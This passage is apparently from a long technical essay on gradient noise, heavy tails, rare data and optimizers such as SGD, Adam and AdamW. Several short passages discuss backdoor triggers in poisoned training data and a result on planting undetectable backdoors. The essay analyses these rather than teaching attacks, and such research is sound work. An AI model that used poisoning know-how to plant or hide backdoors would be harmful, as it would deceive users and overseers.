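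The experiment by Dang and colleagues does show that batch size can matter mainly in a few directions. When they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions of sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million, they removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

### Why the mean path is the noiseless path

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for quadratic losses. Take f(w) = ½wᵀHw, where the matrix H describes the curvature. The gradient is Hw, so an SGD step and its average over all possible noise are

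wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Hwₖ + Uₖ) = (I − ηH)wₖ − ηUₖ

E[wₖ₊₁] = (I − ηH) E[wₖ], because E[Uₖ] = 0.

The second line is the update rule of noiseless gradient descent. The mean of many noisy runs that start from the same weights therefore follows the noiseless path exactly. The theorem also shows that more noise never lowers the average loss across runs.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The calculation above requires only that the noise have a mean of zero, so it would also hold for such noise with a tail index of 1.5. But the variance and the expected loss would then be infinite, and a single run could end up far from the mean path.

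How far a run strays depends on the curvature of the loss. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the effect of an earlier shock by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and h = 1, less than 0.01% of a shock remains after 10,000 steps, but with h = 0.01 about 90% remains. So shocks fade in sharply curved directions, however heavy the tails, and accumulate in nearly flat ones. If the noise has a tail index below 2, a single shock could dominate the accumulated noise in the flat directions.

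The theorem also assumes a quadratic loss, which has only one basin, so it excludes cases where noise sends runs to different basins. When there are two basins, the mean path may not resemble any actual run. If half of all runs end at −1 and the other half at +1, their mean is 0, where no run ends.

The assumption of constant variance is also unrealistic. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of untrained language models a distance r in random directions and measured the gradient noise there. Its variance was a constant plus a term that grew roughly in proportion to r for a 100-million-parameter model and to r^1.5 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The mean-path calculation still holds, because the noise averages zero at every point.

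*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a non-quadratic loss. The networks it studies only multiply matrices, but they learn in stages, starting with the strongest patterns in the data. With Gaussian noise, the networks learned the patterns in the same order but took longer to learn each one. The derivation assumes a special alignment between layers, though experiments without it gave similar results. The paper also cites work in which noise leads a related kind of network to a different, sparser solution, so the result does not hold for all simple models.

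### When a Gaussian equation is good enough

The Gaussian counterpart of the Lévy-flight model is

dw = −∇f(w) dt + (ηΣ(w))^(1/2) dB,

where Σ(w) is the covariance of the gradient noise at w and B is Brownian motion. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested whether it describes real training. They replaced the noise of SGD with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and both versions reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification task. They also replaced each SGD step with many smaller steps, in a way that provably approaches the Gaussian equation, and test accuracy stayed the same in standard settings. If accuracy had depended on a few extreme draws, both changes should have affected it.

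Li and colleagues show that the equation can fail when the learning rate is large, and they give an example in which non-Gaussian noise alone makes it fail. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues argue that the equation's simplest form, with constant noise, can describe SGD well only if the weights have a tail index of at least 2.

Similar equations exist for adaptive optimizers. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives one for Adam, assuming noise with bounded moments and little skew. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) covers AdamW and allows some heavy-tailed noise, such as Student t noise. But such equations don't always give good predictions. Dang and colleagues used one to derive a rule for adjusting the settings of Muon, a newer optimizer, to the batch size. In language-model training with batches of a million tokens or more, the rule did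 worse than keeping the settings fixed.

### What averages can hide

The main objection is that two models can match in average loss and average predictions while differing on very rare inputs, such as those that trigger a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one document out of 40,000, as in the earlier example, even completely different responses to it add at most 0.000025 to the average distance between the two models' predictions. If one model's loss on those documents is higher by 5, its average loss rises by 0.000125, which is an eightieth of the difference that Merrill and colleagues treated as negligible.

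Models with equal losses can also differ in much more ordinary ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained 3-billion-parameter models to nearly the same pretraining loss with two optimizers, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by up to 15%. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found the same kind of gap on simplified data sets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that models with equally low average error can behave differently on data unlike their training data. Chen and colleagues produced their difference by changing the optimizer, so such differences do not have to come from gradient noise.

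*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives an extreme example of the objection. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who tampers with the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Such a backdoor requires a deliberate attacker, so the result is not evidence that unlucky batches create backdoors. But it does mean that even a much finer comparison than average loss or average distance could miss one.

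Vyas and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing models' predictions. They measure the distance between predictions on each input before averaging, so they would detect two models that have the same loss but make different mistakes on common inputs. The comparison can't detect differences that appear only on inputs outside the test set.

The theory of Gaussian equations suggests a stronger reply, since in principle it covers behaviour on rare inputs. It compares SGD with the equation by averaging any sufficiently smooth function of the weights over training runs, and that function can be the probability that the model complies with one particular triggered request. But the theory's guarantees typically allow an error of Cη, where η is the learning rate and C is an unspecified constant. If C = 1 and η = 0.001, SGD could produce a backdoor in one run in 2,000 while the equation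 never produced one. Li and colleagues' experiments also compared overall accuracy, not responses to triggers.

Noiseless training, which follows the golden path, could learn a backdoor, because the gradient over all the data includes every poisoned example, however small their share. If it did, and noise averaged out, the backdoor would appear in nearly every run. Rare examples can therefore matter under the hypothesis, as long as their effect does not depend on which examples happen to be sampled at each step.

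## The case that rare examples matter, but through many ordinary steps

In the third view, the heavy tail is in the data rather than the gradient noise. Text contains a few very common words, many rare ones, and facts that only a few documents mention. Image collections contain unusual pictures of ordinary things. On this view, rare examples change a model because they push its weights in the same direction every time they appear, even if no single push is large.

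### A steady push against random noise

Suppose a group of similar examples moves the weights by s in one direction each time one is sampled. After n exposures, the total is s · n. Over N steps, noise with mean zero and finite variance σ² adds up to only about σ√N. The table uses s = σ = 1 and one exposure every hundred steps. It also includes a column for noise with a tail index of 1.5, leaving out constant factors.

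| Steps | Total push | Noise, finite variance | Noise, tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 464 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 2,154 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With finite variance, the accumulated push from the exposures exceeds the accumulated noise after 10,000 steps, even though each exposure moves the weights no farther than the noise does in an ordinary step. With heavy tails, this takes longer. For any α above 1, the push eventually exceeds the noise, because the push grows as N and the noise only as N^(1/α), but at α = 1.5 that takes a million steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, one extreme draw of the noise could outweigh all 1,000 exposures.

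Removing one exposure out of 1,000 removes only a thousandth of their combined contribution to training, so a removal test would have to take out the whole group. Training again with a new shuffle should reproduce the behaviour, because shuffling changes when the exposures come but not how many there are.

The calculation assumes that the push stays the same size and that nothing undoes it. In real training, the push shrinks as the model learns the examples, and other data may push the weights back between exposures. But the basic contrast also appears in a simulation from *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), which trained 100 weights on a quadratic loss with different amounts of Gaussian noise. Early in training, SGD's progress depended on the number of steps and hardly at all on the noise.

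### Why gradient descent learns rare words slowly

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which makes the frequency of the kth most common word proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, each word outside the top thousand would make up less than one word in 11,000, but together these words would make up about a third of all text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, call this pattern heavy-tailed class imbalance. A class is a possible answer, which for a language model is a possible next token.

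In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group.

A simple model explains the difference. Give each class k its own weight wₖ and the loss ½wₖ², and let the overall loss be the average of these, weighted by the class frequencies πₖ. Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

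wₖ ← (1 − ηπₖ) wₖ.

If the most common class makes up a tenth of the data, a learning rate of 10 takes its weight to the minimum in one step. For a class a thousand times rarer, each step leaves 0.999 of the remaining distance, so the weight needs about 700 steps to get halfway. Raising the learning rate can't fix this, because above 20 the common class's weight diverges.

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The frequency πₖ of class k affects the size of the gradient but not its sign, so the model learns rare and common classes equally fast. Adam has a similar effect because it rescales each weight's step. Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a classifier in which all examples of a class are identical. The loss on class k falls as 1/(πₖt) under continuous-time gradient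 descent, but exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on πₖ, under sign descent. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because each class has its own input coordinate.

Earlier researchers had attributed Adam's advantage to its robustness to heavy-tailed gradient noise. To test whether noise was necessary for that advantage, Kunstner and colleagues computed the gradient over all the data at every step, which removes batch noise. In one experiment, they started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and marking a corner with a barcode. On the original set, both gradient descent and Adam reduced the loss to zero. On the enlarged set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both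 the rare and the original classes.

So rare data can be hard to learn even when every step is exact, but imbalance alone does not guarantee this. Kunstner and colleagues note that gradient descent fits all classes quickly if the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that a step on one example barely affects the others.

### Learning nothing but word frequencies

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, removed one part of a small language model after another until it could learn only how common each token is. Sign descent kept its advantage over gradient descent at every stage, and also when they removed batch noise. The remaining model has one adjustable score θₖ per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Its gradient is

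softmax(θ) − p,

where p is the list of true frequencies. With 10,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law, the token ranked 5,000th is twice as common as the one ranked 10,000th, so their scores should end up ln 2, or about 0.69, apart. But both are so rare that the first step of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 1, moves the scores only 0.00001 apart. At that pace, the gap would take nearly 70,000 steps to open.

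This is the core of their proof that gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size d, if the learning rate doesn't grow with d. For sign descent, the number grows only about as fast as (log d)². The result is a clear case of learning through a very large number of tiny, consistent steps, but it concerns learning speed and doesn't show that rare tokens change anything else about a model.

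The proof does not cover Adam. Yadav and colleagues found that Adam also beats gradient descent in this model, but that existing theory of Adam cannot explain why.

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) bounds the gradients that different tokens produce in a model's output layer. For rare tokens that the model has not yet learned, the average squared gradient is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token a hundred times rarer therefore has a root-mean-square gradient about a tenth as large.

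### What batch size and architecture change

Srećković and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of gradients, shrank with smaller batches. If the advantage came from coping with noise, it should have grown, because smaller batches make gradients noisier. The team trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned both optimizers carefully. SGD with momentum matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences but fell well behind with batches of 1,024. In a longer run with batches of 16, SGD overtook Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model.

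The same experiments show that imbalance alone doesn't explain SGD's extra lag on rare tokens. With large batches, SGD lagged on all tokens and most on the rare ones, but with small batches the extra lag disappeared, although the text was just as imbalanced. The steady-push calculation suggests this is because small pushes towards rare tokens add up over more steps. For a fixed amount of text, batches of 64 allow sixteen times as many steps as batches of 1,024. Srećković and colleagues confirmed that SGD improves greatly at larger batch sizes when it gets more steps.

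Yadav and colleagues found a matching pattern in their minimal model, where sign descent did worse than SGD with batches of 64 or 1,024 tokens and better with batches of 32,768. Most rare tokens are absent from a small batch, and sign descent then lowers their scores by a full step.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam and SGD on text, images, molecules and DNA, and concluded that no single factor explains the gap. On human DNA, with a vocabulary of only five tokens, most about equally common, SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. On a version of ImageNet with heavy-tailed classes, the gap fell from 0.183 to 0.012 when they modernized the network and clipped its gradients. In most settings, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the crossover point depended on the data and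 the architecture.

Class imbalance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to outperform SGD, and the ImageNet result suggests that rare classes don't always hold SGD back. But this dispute is mainly about why one optimizer beats another. Rare data can still shape the course of training without any batch noise, which is the more relevant finding here.

### Adam can underestimate the rarest tokens

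The steady-push calculation adds up exposures at full size, as plain SGD does. Adam's rescaling changes the sum, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that this change can disadvantage rare tokens.

The gradient pushes a token's score down slightly in each batch where the token is missing, and up much more strongly when it appears. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which is largest just after the token appears and then decays. This shrinks the rare upward push the most, and shrinks the many later downward pushes less and less.

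For tokens that appear at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients:

ρ = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

Here κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. With a memory of 20 steps, a common setting for language models, a token that appears every 20 steps gets 77% of its true frequency, one that appears every 100 steps gets 22%, and one every 200 steps gets about 3%. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

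A small language model trained on artificial data using Adam with this memory assigned rare tokens, on average (geometric mean), about 7% of their true probability, compared with 94% when the memory was 1,000 steps. Kar tested this only on small synthetic problems, and with millions of tokens per batch it would affect only extremely rare tokens. It could matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are often small. So what a model learns from rare data depends on the spacing of the exposures and the optimizer's settings, as well as the number of exposures.

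### Groups that pull in opposite directions

Rare examples can also cause sudden changes. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, studied pairs of small groups of examples that share a strong feature but have different labels. In CIFAR-10, for example, most images with a bright blue background show planes, but some show birds or other things. If the network relies more on the rule "sky means plane", its loss falls on the planes and rises on the other images with that background.

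Suppose one weight u measures how strongly the network applies this rule, with u = 0 as the balance point. The planes contribute ¼h(u − 1)² to the loss, and the other sky pictures contribute ¼h(u + 1)². At u = 0 their gradients are −h/2 and h/2, which cancel even if both are large. The combined loss has curvature h, so each step of gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the balance is stable as long as h is below 20. At h = 21 the factor is −1.1, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 in just over 70 steps, changing sign at each step. The loss is then high on the planes after one step and high on the other pictures after the next.

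The curvature can cross this limit because training amplifies useful features, which makes the output more sensitive to how the network uses them. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that curvature grows this way in a two-layer linear network where a few examples carry a large feature with opposing effects. They show the resulting oscillation in simulations but do not prove it. In their account, the overall loss eventually spikes, and then either the network relies less on the feature or its weights jump to another basin.

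To look for such groups in real networks, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, tracked the loss on every image, and selected the images whose loss changed most in a single step. These included planes and other objects against the sky, and cars and trucks with prominent wheels and headlights. The losses of paired groups moved in opposite directions in growing swings, and the larger swings coincided with spikes in the overall loss. The network's predictions for a plain sky-coloured image alternated between "plane" and other classes, as the toy model implies.

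The researchers saw similar patterns in other image networks and in a small language model. In the language model, one pair of groups consisted of texts where a colon comes before "the" and texts where it comes before a line break. The pattern persisted with random batches of 128 images, though it was less regular. However, the researchers sorted the images into groups by eye, and they present the causal link to training instability as a conjecture.

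### Abrupt events without an unlucky draw

Opposing signals fall between the jump and the steady push. The spike is sudden and involves rare examples, but it needs no extreme draw of noise, and no single step causes it. In the toy model, skipping one of the 70 steps would only delay the spike by one step, whereas removing one of the two groups would remove the conflict. A search for the batch that "caused" the spike could therefore find an unremarkable batch, because the cause is a pattern spread across the data and a learning rate too large for the curvature.

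The idea also suggests another way to interpret heavy-tailed gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that Adam is good at handling strong, directed signals that oppose each other, not heavy-tailed noise. Larger batches average out noise but don't necessarily weaken such signals. In a small network, SGD bounced back and forth across the valley in the loss much as noiseless gradient descent did, while Adam moved smoothly along one side.

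*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that shared direction matters. Training is at the edge of stability when the largest curvature hovers around 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent overshoots. The researchers trained small networks with exact gradients on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, including 50 artificial outliers shifted away from the typical image of their class. When a run reached the edge, they split it into two copies, keeping the learning rate in one and halving it in the other, which moved the second copy away from the edge.

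The copy that stayed at the edge learned the outliers faster and typical images more slowly. This advantage largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues shifted the outliers by the same distance in random directions, so the outliers had to push the network in a common direction, not just be unusual. Poisoned examples that share a trigger might do the same, but the experiments did not include any. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew.

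## Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed in real networks

The consistent effect of rare examples adds up and eventually exceeds the accumulated noise, but the number of steps this takes depends on the noise's tail index. In the earlier calculation, it took 10,000 steps with finite variance and a million at an index of 1.5. Estimates of the index for real networks range from about 1 to 2, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers pooled data to get a large enough sample. Some combined the noise of all the weights, while others followed one weight over many batches.

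### Estimating a tail index

The simplest way to estimate the tail index is to count how many values exceed higher and higher thresholds. Suppose 1,000 values out of 100,000 are larger than 10, and 32 are larger than 100. Values ten times as large are then about 32 times rarer, and since 10^1.5 is about 32, the tail index is 1.5. This method uses only the largest values, so it needs a big sample.

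Şimşekli and colleagues chose a method for α-stable distributions that uses the whole sample. It relies on the fact that a sum of K such values is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one of them. They split the sample into blocks of K values, added up each block, and compared the sums Y with the single values X:

α̂ = ln K / (mean of ln|Y| − mean of ln|X|).

If values are summed in blocks of 100, the estimate is 2 when the sums are about 10 times as large as single values, and 1.5 when they are about 21.5 times as large.

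The method recovered the right index from simulated stable data, but it assumes that the values are independent and come from one stable distribution. If either assumption fails, anything that makes the sums grow faster than √K lowers the estimate, even if the sample contains no extreme values. For instance, if all the values in each block were equal, every sum would be K times as large as a single value and the estimate would be 1.

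### Across weights or across batches

Suppose a researcher holds a network's weights fixed and computes the gradient noise for every weight on many batches. The results fill a table with one row per weight and one column per batch. The argument about unlucky batches depends on the rows, because each row shows how the noise in one weight varies from batch to batch. A column shows how the noise in a single batch varies across weights, and it can contain a few huge values just because some weights always have noisier gradients than others.

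Pooling gradient noise across weights can make it look heavy-tailed even when the noise in each weight is Gaussian. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in a tenth of a network's weights and 0.01 in the rest. The pooled values have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and about one in 90 of them lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a single Gaussian. These large values all fall on the same tenth of the weights and are ordinary for those weights. Every batch contains about the same number of them, so no batch stands out.

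The block-sum method is misleading here too. If each block of 10,000 values contains the same mix of weights, its sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.32 = 32. The logarithmic average of the single values corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.016, because most weights have very little noise. The ratio is about 2,000, so the estimated tail index is ln 10,000 / ln 2,000, or about 1.2, although the correct value for every weight is 2.

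If the standard deviation of the noise varies more smoothly across weights, the pooled noise can have an exact power-law tail. For example, if the share of weights with a standard deviation above s falls as s^(−1.5), the pooled noise has a tail index of 1.5, even though each weight's noise is Gaussian.

### The dispute from 2019 to 2024

At every hundredth step, Şimşekli and colleagues divided the training data into batches, computed each batch's noise vector and joined the vectors into one list, pooling values across batches and weights. For a network with a million weights, 50,000 training images and their usual batch size of 500, this gives 100 million values, which they would have split into blocks of about 10,000 values each.

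They used plain SGD to train fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the estimated index was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks. For AlexNet it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform reasonably well. These values are close to the estimate of 1.2 in the example above, where all the noise is Gaussian.

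The estimated tail index hardly changed with batch size, which the researchers took as evidence that the noise does not become Gaussian in large batches. But both stable noise and Gaussian noise with scales that differ across weights would produce this result. Averaging stable variables leaves their tail index unchanged. With Gaussian noise, a larger batch shrinks the noise in every weight by the same factor, so the pooled distribution keeps its shape.

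Later that year, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) instead compared noise across batches in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. Every 100 steps, they drew 1,000 batches, projected each noise vector onto 1,000 random directions, and ran standard normality tests on the values in each direction. In the image classifier ResNet-18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. Other networks behaved similarly.

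Panigrahi and colleagues argued that even the small-batch noise was unlikely to be stable, since stable noise would have remained non-Gaussian in larger batches. They also criticized the 2019 estimates for assuming a stable distribution and independent coordinates. However, their own method can miss some heavy tails because it tests the noise along random directions. Each direction mixes all the weights in small proportions, so an extreme value in one weight out of a million would barely change the result. The tests are better at detecting batches that are extreme in many weights at once.

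Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) challenged the use of stable distributions more directly in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*. Fitting a stable distribution with an index below 2 assumes that the noise has infinite variance. They showed that, with common activation and loss functions, gradients have finite variance as long as the input data have finite fourth moments, which bounded pixel values always do. The ordinary central limit theorem then applies, and heavy tails mean only that the batches are too small for the noise to be close to Gaussian.

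The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the noise in a batch of size B can still be from Gaussian. After rescaling to unit variance, its cumulative distribution differs from the Gaussian one by at most

A β / (σ³ √B),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise from a single example, β is the mean of its cubed absolute value, and A is a universal constant. Making the batch four times as large halves this bound.

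Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradient noise in each weight of two classifiers on CIFAR-10 was Gaussian. In the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the share of weights whose noise passed the test rose from about zero with batches of 64 to 56% with batches of 2,048. In ResNet-56, the share was above 85% even with batches of 64.

These percentages are hard to interpret. With 200 batches instead of 600, the AlexNet figure was 74%, because a smaller sample gives the test less power to detect a deviation. Weights whose noise never varied also passed as Gaussian. More importantly, the theorem limits the absolute difference between the distributions, which barely constrains rare events. A difference of 0.001 would still allow one batch in a thousand, or a hundred in a run of 100,000 steps, to be far more extreme than any plausible Gaussian draw.

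In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested rows and columns separately. They held the weights fixed, computed gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 images, and checked whether the values followed a power law or a Gaussian. The table gives the results for LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 weights, on CIFAR-10 before training.

| | Passed as a power law | Passed as Gaussian |
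|---|---|---|
| Across weights, for one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| Across batches, for one weight | 0% of weights | 66.8% of weights |

The pattern was the same in a trained LeNet and in larger networks. Xie and colleagues attributed the power law across weights to the covariance of the gradients, meaning that the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. They concluded that the conflicting studies had measured different things, and that the heavy tails were real but did not come from random batches.

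This explains most of the earlier conflict, but not everything in the second row. If the noise were Gaussian in every weight, about 95% of the weights would have passed the test for Gaussian noise, but the share stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. The remaining weights also failed the test for a power law. That doesn't rule out stable noise, because a stable distribution follows a power law only in its tail and might fail a test for a pure power law.

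Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, revived the case for stable noise using measurements across batches. They fitted a Gaussian and a stable distribution separately for each weight, so each weight had its own stable index. The table shows some of their results, with errors averaged over about 10,000 weights. The first two models are image classifiers, CLIP matches images with captions, and Stable Diffusion generates images from text.

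| Model | Batch size | Error of Gaussian fit | Error of stable fit | Weights that the stable distribution fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 32 | 0.0649 | 0.0066 | 99.7% |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 64 | 0.0108 | 0.0010 | 99.6% |
| CLIP-base | 256 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 96.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 94.9% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Gaussian is a stable distribution with α = 2, so a stable fit in which α can vary should almost always do at least as well. The size of the errors is more informative. The stable fit's error was about a tenth of the Gaussian fit's for the two classifiers, but only 7% to 10% lower for the other two models. Battash and colleagues compared only these two families, so a distribution with fairly heavy tails and finite variance might have fitted better than either.

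In an earlier version of the same paper, Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) also fitted a stable distribution with a single index for all weights, as the 2019 model had assumed. They sampled 150 weights from three ResNet classifiers trained with batches of 400. In all three, the stable distribution with a single index fitted worse on average than a Gaussian. For ResNet-18, the average error was 0.155 with a single index, 0.139 for the Gaussian and 0.065 with a separate index for each weight, although the errors varied widely.

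By 2024, the original estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 had little support as a description of unlucky batches. There was still good evidence that the noise in many individual weights deviates from a Gaussian, especially in small batches, and by amounts that vary between weights. But the fits to stable distributions did not show how far the tails extend, which matters most for the claim that one step can decide the outcome.

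### Current measurements in language models

Language models train on more varied data than these classifiers, and usually with much larger batches. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient noise in nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, during pretraining on C4. They used settings for models with 124 million parameters and batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens per batch. The smaller Olmo 3 model started with batches sixteen times as large.

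At the start of training, the noise in randomly chosen weights had visibly heavier tails than a Gaussian. This comparison is across batches, so unequal scales among the weights can't explain the heavier tails. Yu and colleagues estimated the tail index at saved checkpoints with the block-sum method from 2019, so their estimates depend on the same assumptions about stable and independent values.

They also found that the noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient, both at the start and after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps, in all layers. Their theory of sign-based optimizers therefore assumes that the noise in weight i satisfies

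E|gᵢ − ∇ᵢf|^p ≤ σ₀^p + σ₁^p |∇ᵢf|^p,

where gᵢ is the sampled gradient, ∇ᵢf the true one, and σ₀ and σ₁ are constants. The exponent p lies above 1 and is at most 2. A value below 2 allows infinite variance, because the condition then limits only a lower moment of the noise.

Gaussian noise can also look heavy-tailed if its scale grows with the gradient. A sample that spans many steps combines periods of large and small gradients, so it mixes Gaussians of different scales, just as pooling weights does. The largest values then come from whole periods of training, and no single step stands out from its neighbours. This could affect the nanoGPT measurements of noise size, which Yu and colleagues collected over consecutive steps while the weights were changing.

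Likewise, the estimates quoted earlier for two other language models are evidence about unlucky batches only to the extent that they reflect variation between batches at fixed weights. But the wide range across one model's weight matrices, from near 2 down to 1.2, agrees with Battash and colleagues' finding that no single index describes a whole network.

The clearest comparison between batches comes from fine-tuning. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (October 2026), Sahin, Kaya and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They trained for 5,000 steps, with four questions per batch.

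At step 2,500, they computed the gradient over all 4,957 training questions and measured how far each batch gradient was from it. A histogram of these distances resembled one they simulated from a stable distribution with infinite variance. This measurement avoids both kinds of mixing, because it gives one number per batch and all the batches share the same weights. But the visual resemblance is weak evidence for that distribution in particular, because many distributions with finite variance can also produce a long-tailed histogram.

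The researchers also measured the average error at 50 points during training, and it was larger when the weights were farther from their final position. A vision-language model trained on medical images showed the same trend. The scale of the noise therefore changes during fine-tuning, as it does during pretraining, so an estimate at one checkpoint may not describe the whole run.

Extreme noise is also much more likely with batches of four than with the larger batches used in pretraining. An example whose gradient is G times the usual size contributes about G/B to the average over a batch of B examples. The ordinary noise in that average is about 1/√B, so the example's contribution is about G/√B times the ordinary noise. To produce noise 100 times the ordinary level, an example needs a gradient 200 times the usual size in a batch of 4, but about 2,300 times the usual size in a batch of 512.

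Even in fine-tuning, a heavy tail may come from particular examples more than from unlucky combinations of them. By step 2,500, the model had seen each question about twice on average and probably answered most of them confidently, so their gradients would be small. A batch could then have an extreme gradient because it contained a question the model still got wrong.

### How far the tail has to reach

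Wu and colleagues are right that gradient noise has finite variance at any given setting of the weights. One step could still decide the outcome, but only if the noise is heavy-tailed across steps, up to the largest sizes that a training run is likely to sample.

At a tail index of 1.5, the largest of 100,000 independent draws is typically about 100,000^(1/1.5), or 2,150, times the ordinary size. If the power law holds up to at least that size, the largest draw is comparable in size to the sum of all the draws, and a cutoff at some larger size makes almost no difference to the run.

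Now suppose the power law is cut off at 100 times the ordinary size. If the smallest draws have size 1, the variance of one draw is about 27. The sum of 100,000 draws is typically about √(27 × 100,000) ≈ 1,600. The largest draw is at most 100, so removing it changes the sum by at most about 6% of its typical size. One step can therefore dominate only in the first case, even though the index over the smaller values is 1.5 in both.

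Of the samples described above, none with a stated number of batches is large enough to distinguish these cases. At a tail index of 1.5, the largest noise in 1,000 batches is typically about 100 times the ordinary size, and in 5,000 batches about 290 times. Panigrahi's and Xie's tests can therefore show what most batches are like, but they can't confirm or rule out the one-in-100,000 batch that the argument depends on.

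A direct measurement would need around 100,000 batches at a single checkpoint, which would take about as much computation as the training run. Recording gradients during training would take much less, but the scale of the noise changes as the weights do. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing each gradient with those from neighbouring steps, which should separate a single extreme draw that stands out from its neighbours from a noisier period of training.

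## Whether an extreme gradient becomes an extreme update

An extreme gradient can affect a model only through the updates computed from it. Plain SGD multiplies each gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient 1,000 times the ordinary size moves the weights 1,000 times as far. Developers of language models usually limit this effect in two ways. Clipping caps the length of the whole gradient, and AdamW caps how far each weight can move in one step. AdamW's cap also has a side effect that can last for thousands of steps.

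### What clipping lets through

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold to the threshold length. It works best on a gradient that is extreme in every weight at once. For example, if the threshold is 1 and an ordinary gradient has length 0.5, clipping reduces a batch's gradient that is 1,000 times the ordinary size in every weight to twice the ordinary size.

Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, so a gradient concentrated on a few weights can still be very large in each of them. In a model with a billion weights, a gradient of length 0.5 averages about 0.000016 per weight. A gradient of length 1 that falls entirely on 4,096 weights, such as those that represent one token, averages about 0.016 in each, which is about 1,000 times as large. Clipping to a length of 1 would leave this gradient unchanged. A rare token could produce a gradient like this.

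Clipping also shrinks the contributions of the other examples in the batch. If one example raises the batch gradient's length to 100 and the clipping threshold is 1, clipping divides every example's contribution by 100, so the model learns almost nothing from the rest of the batch.

### The largest step AdamW can take

For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

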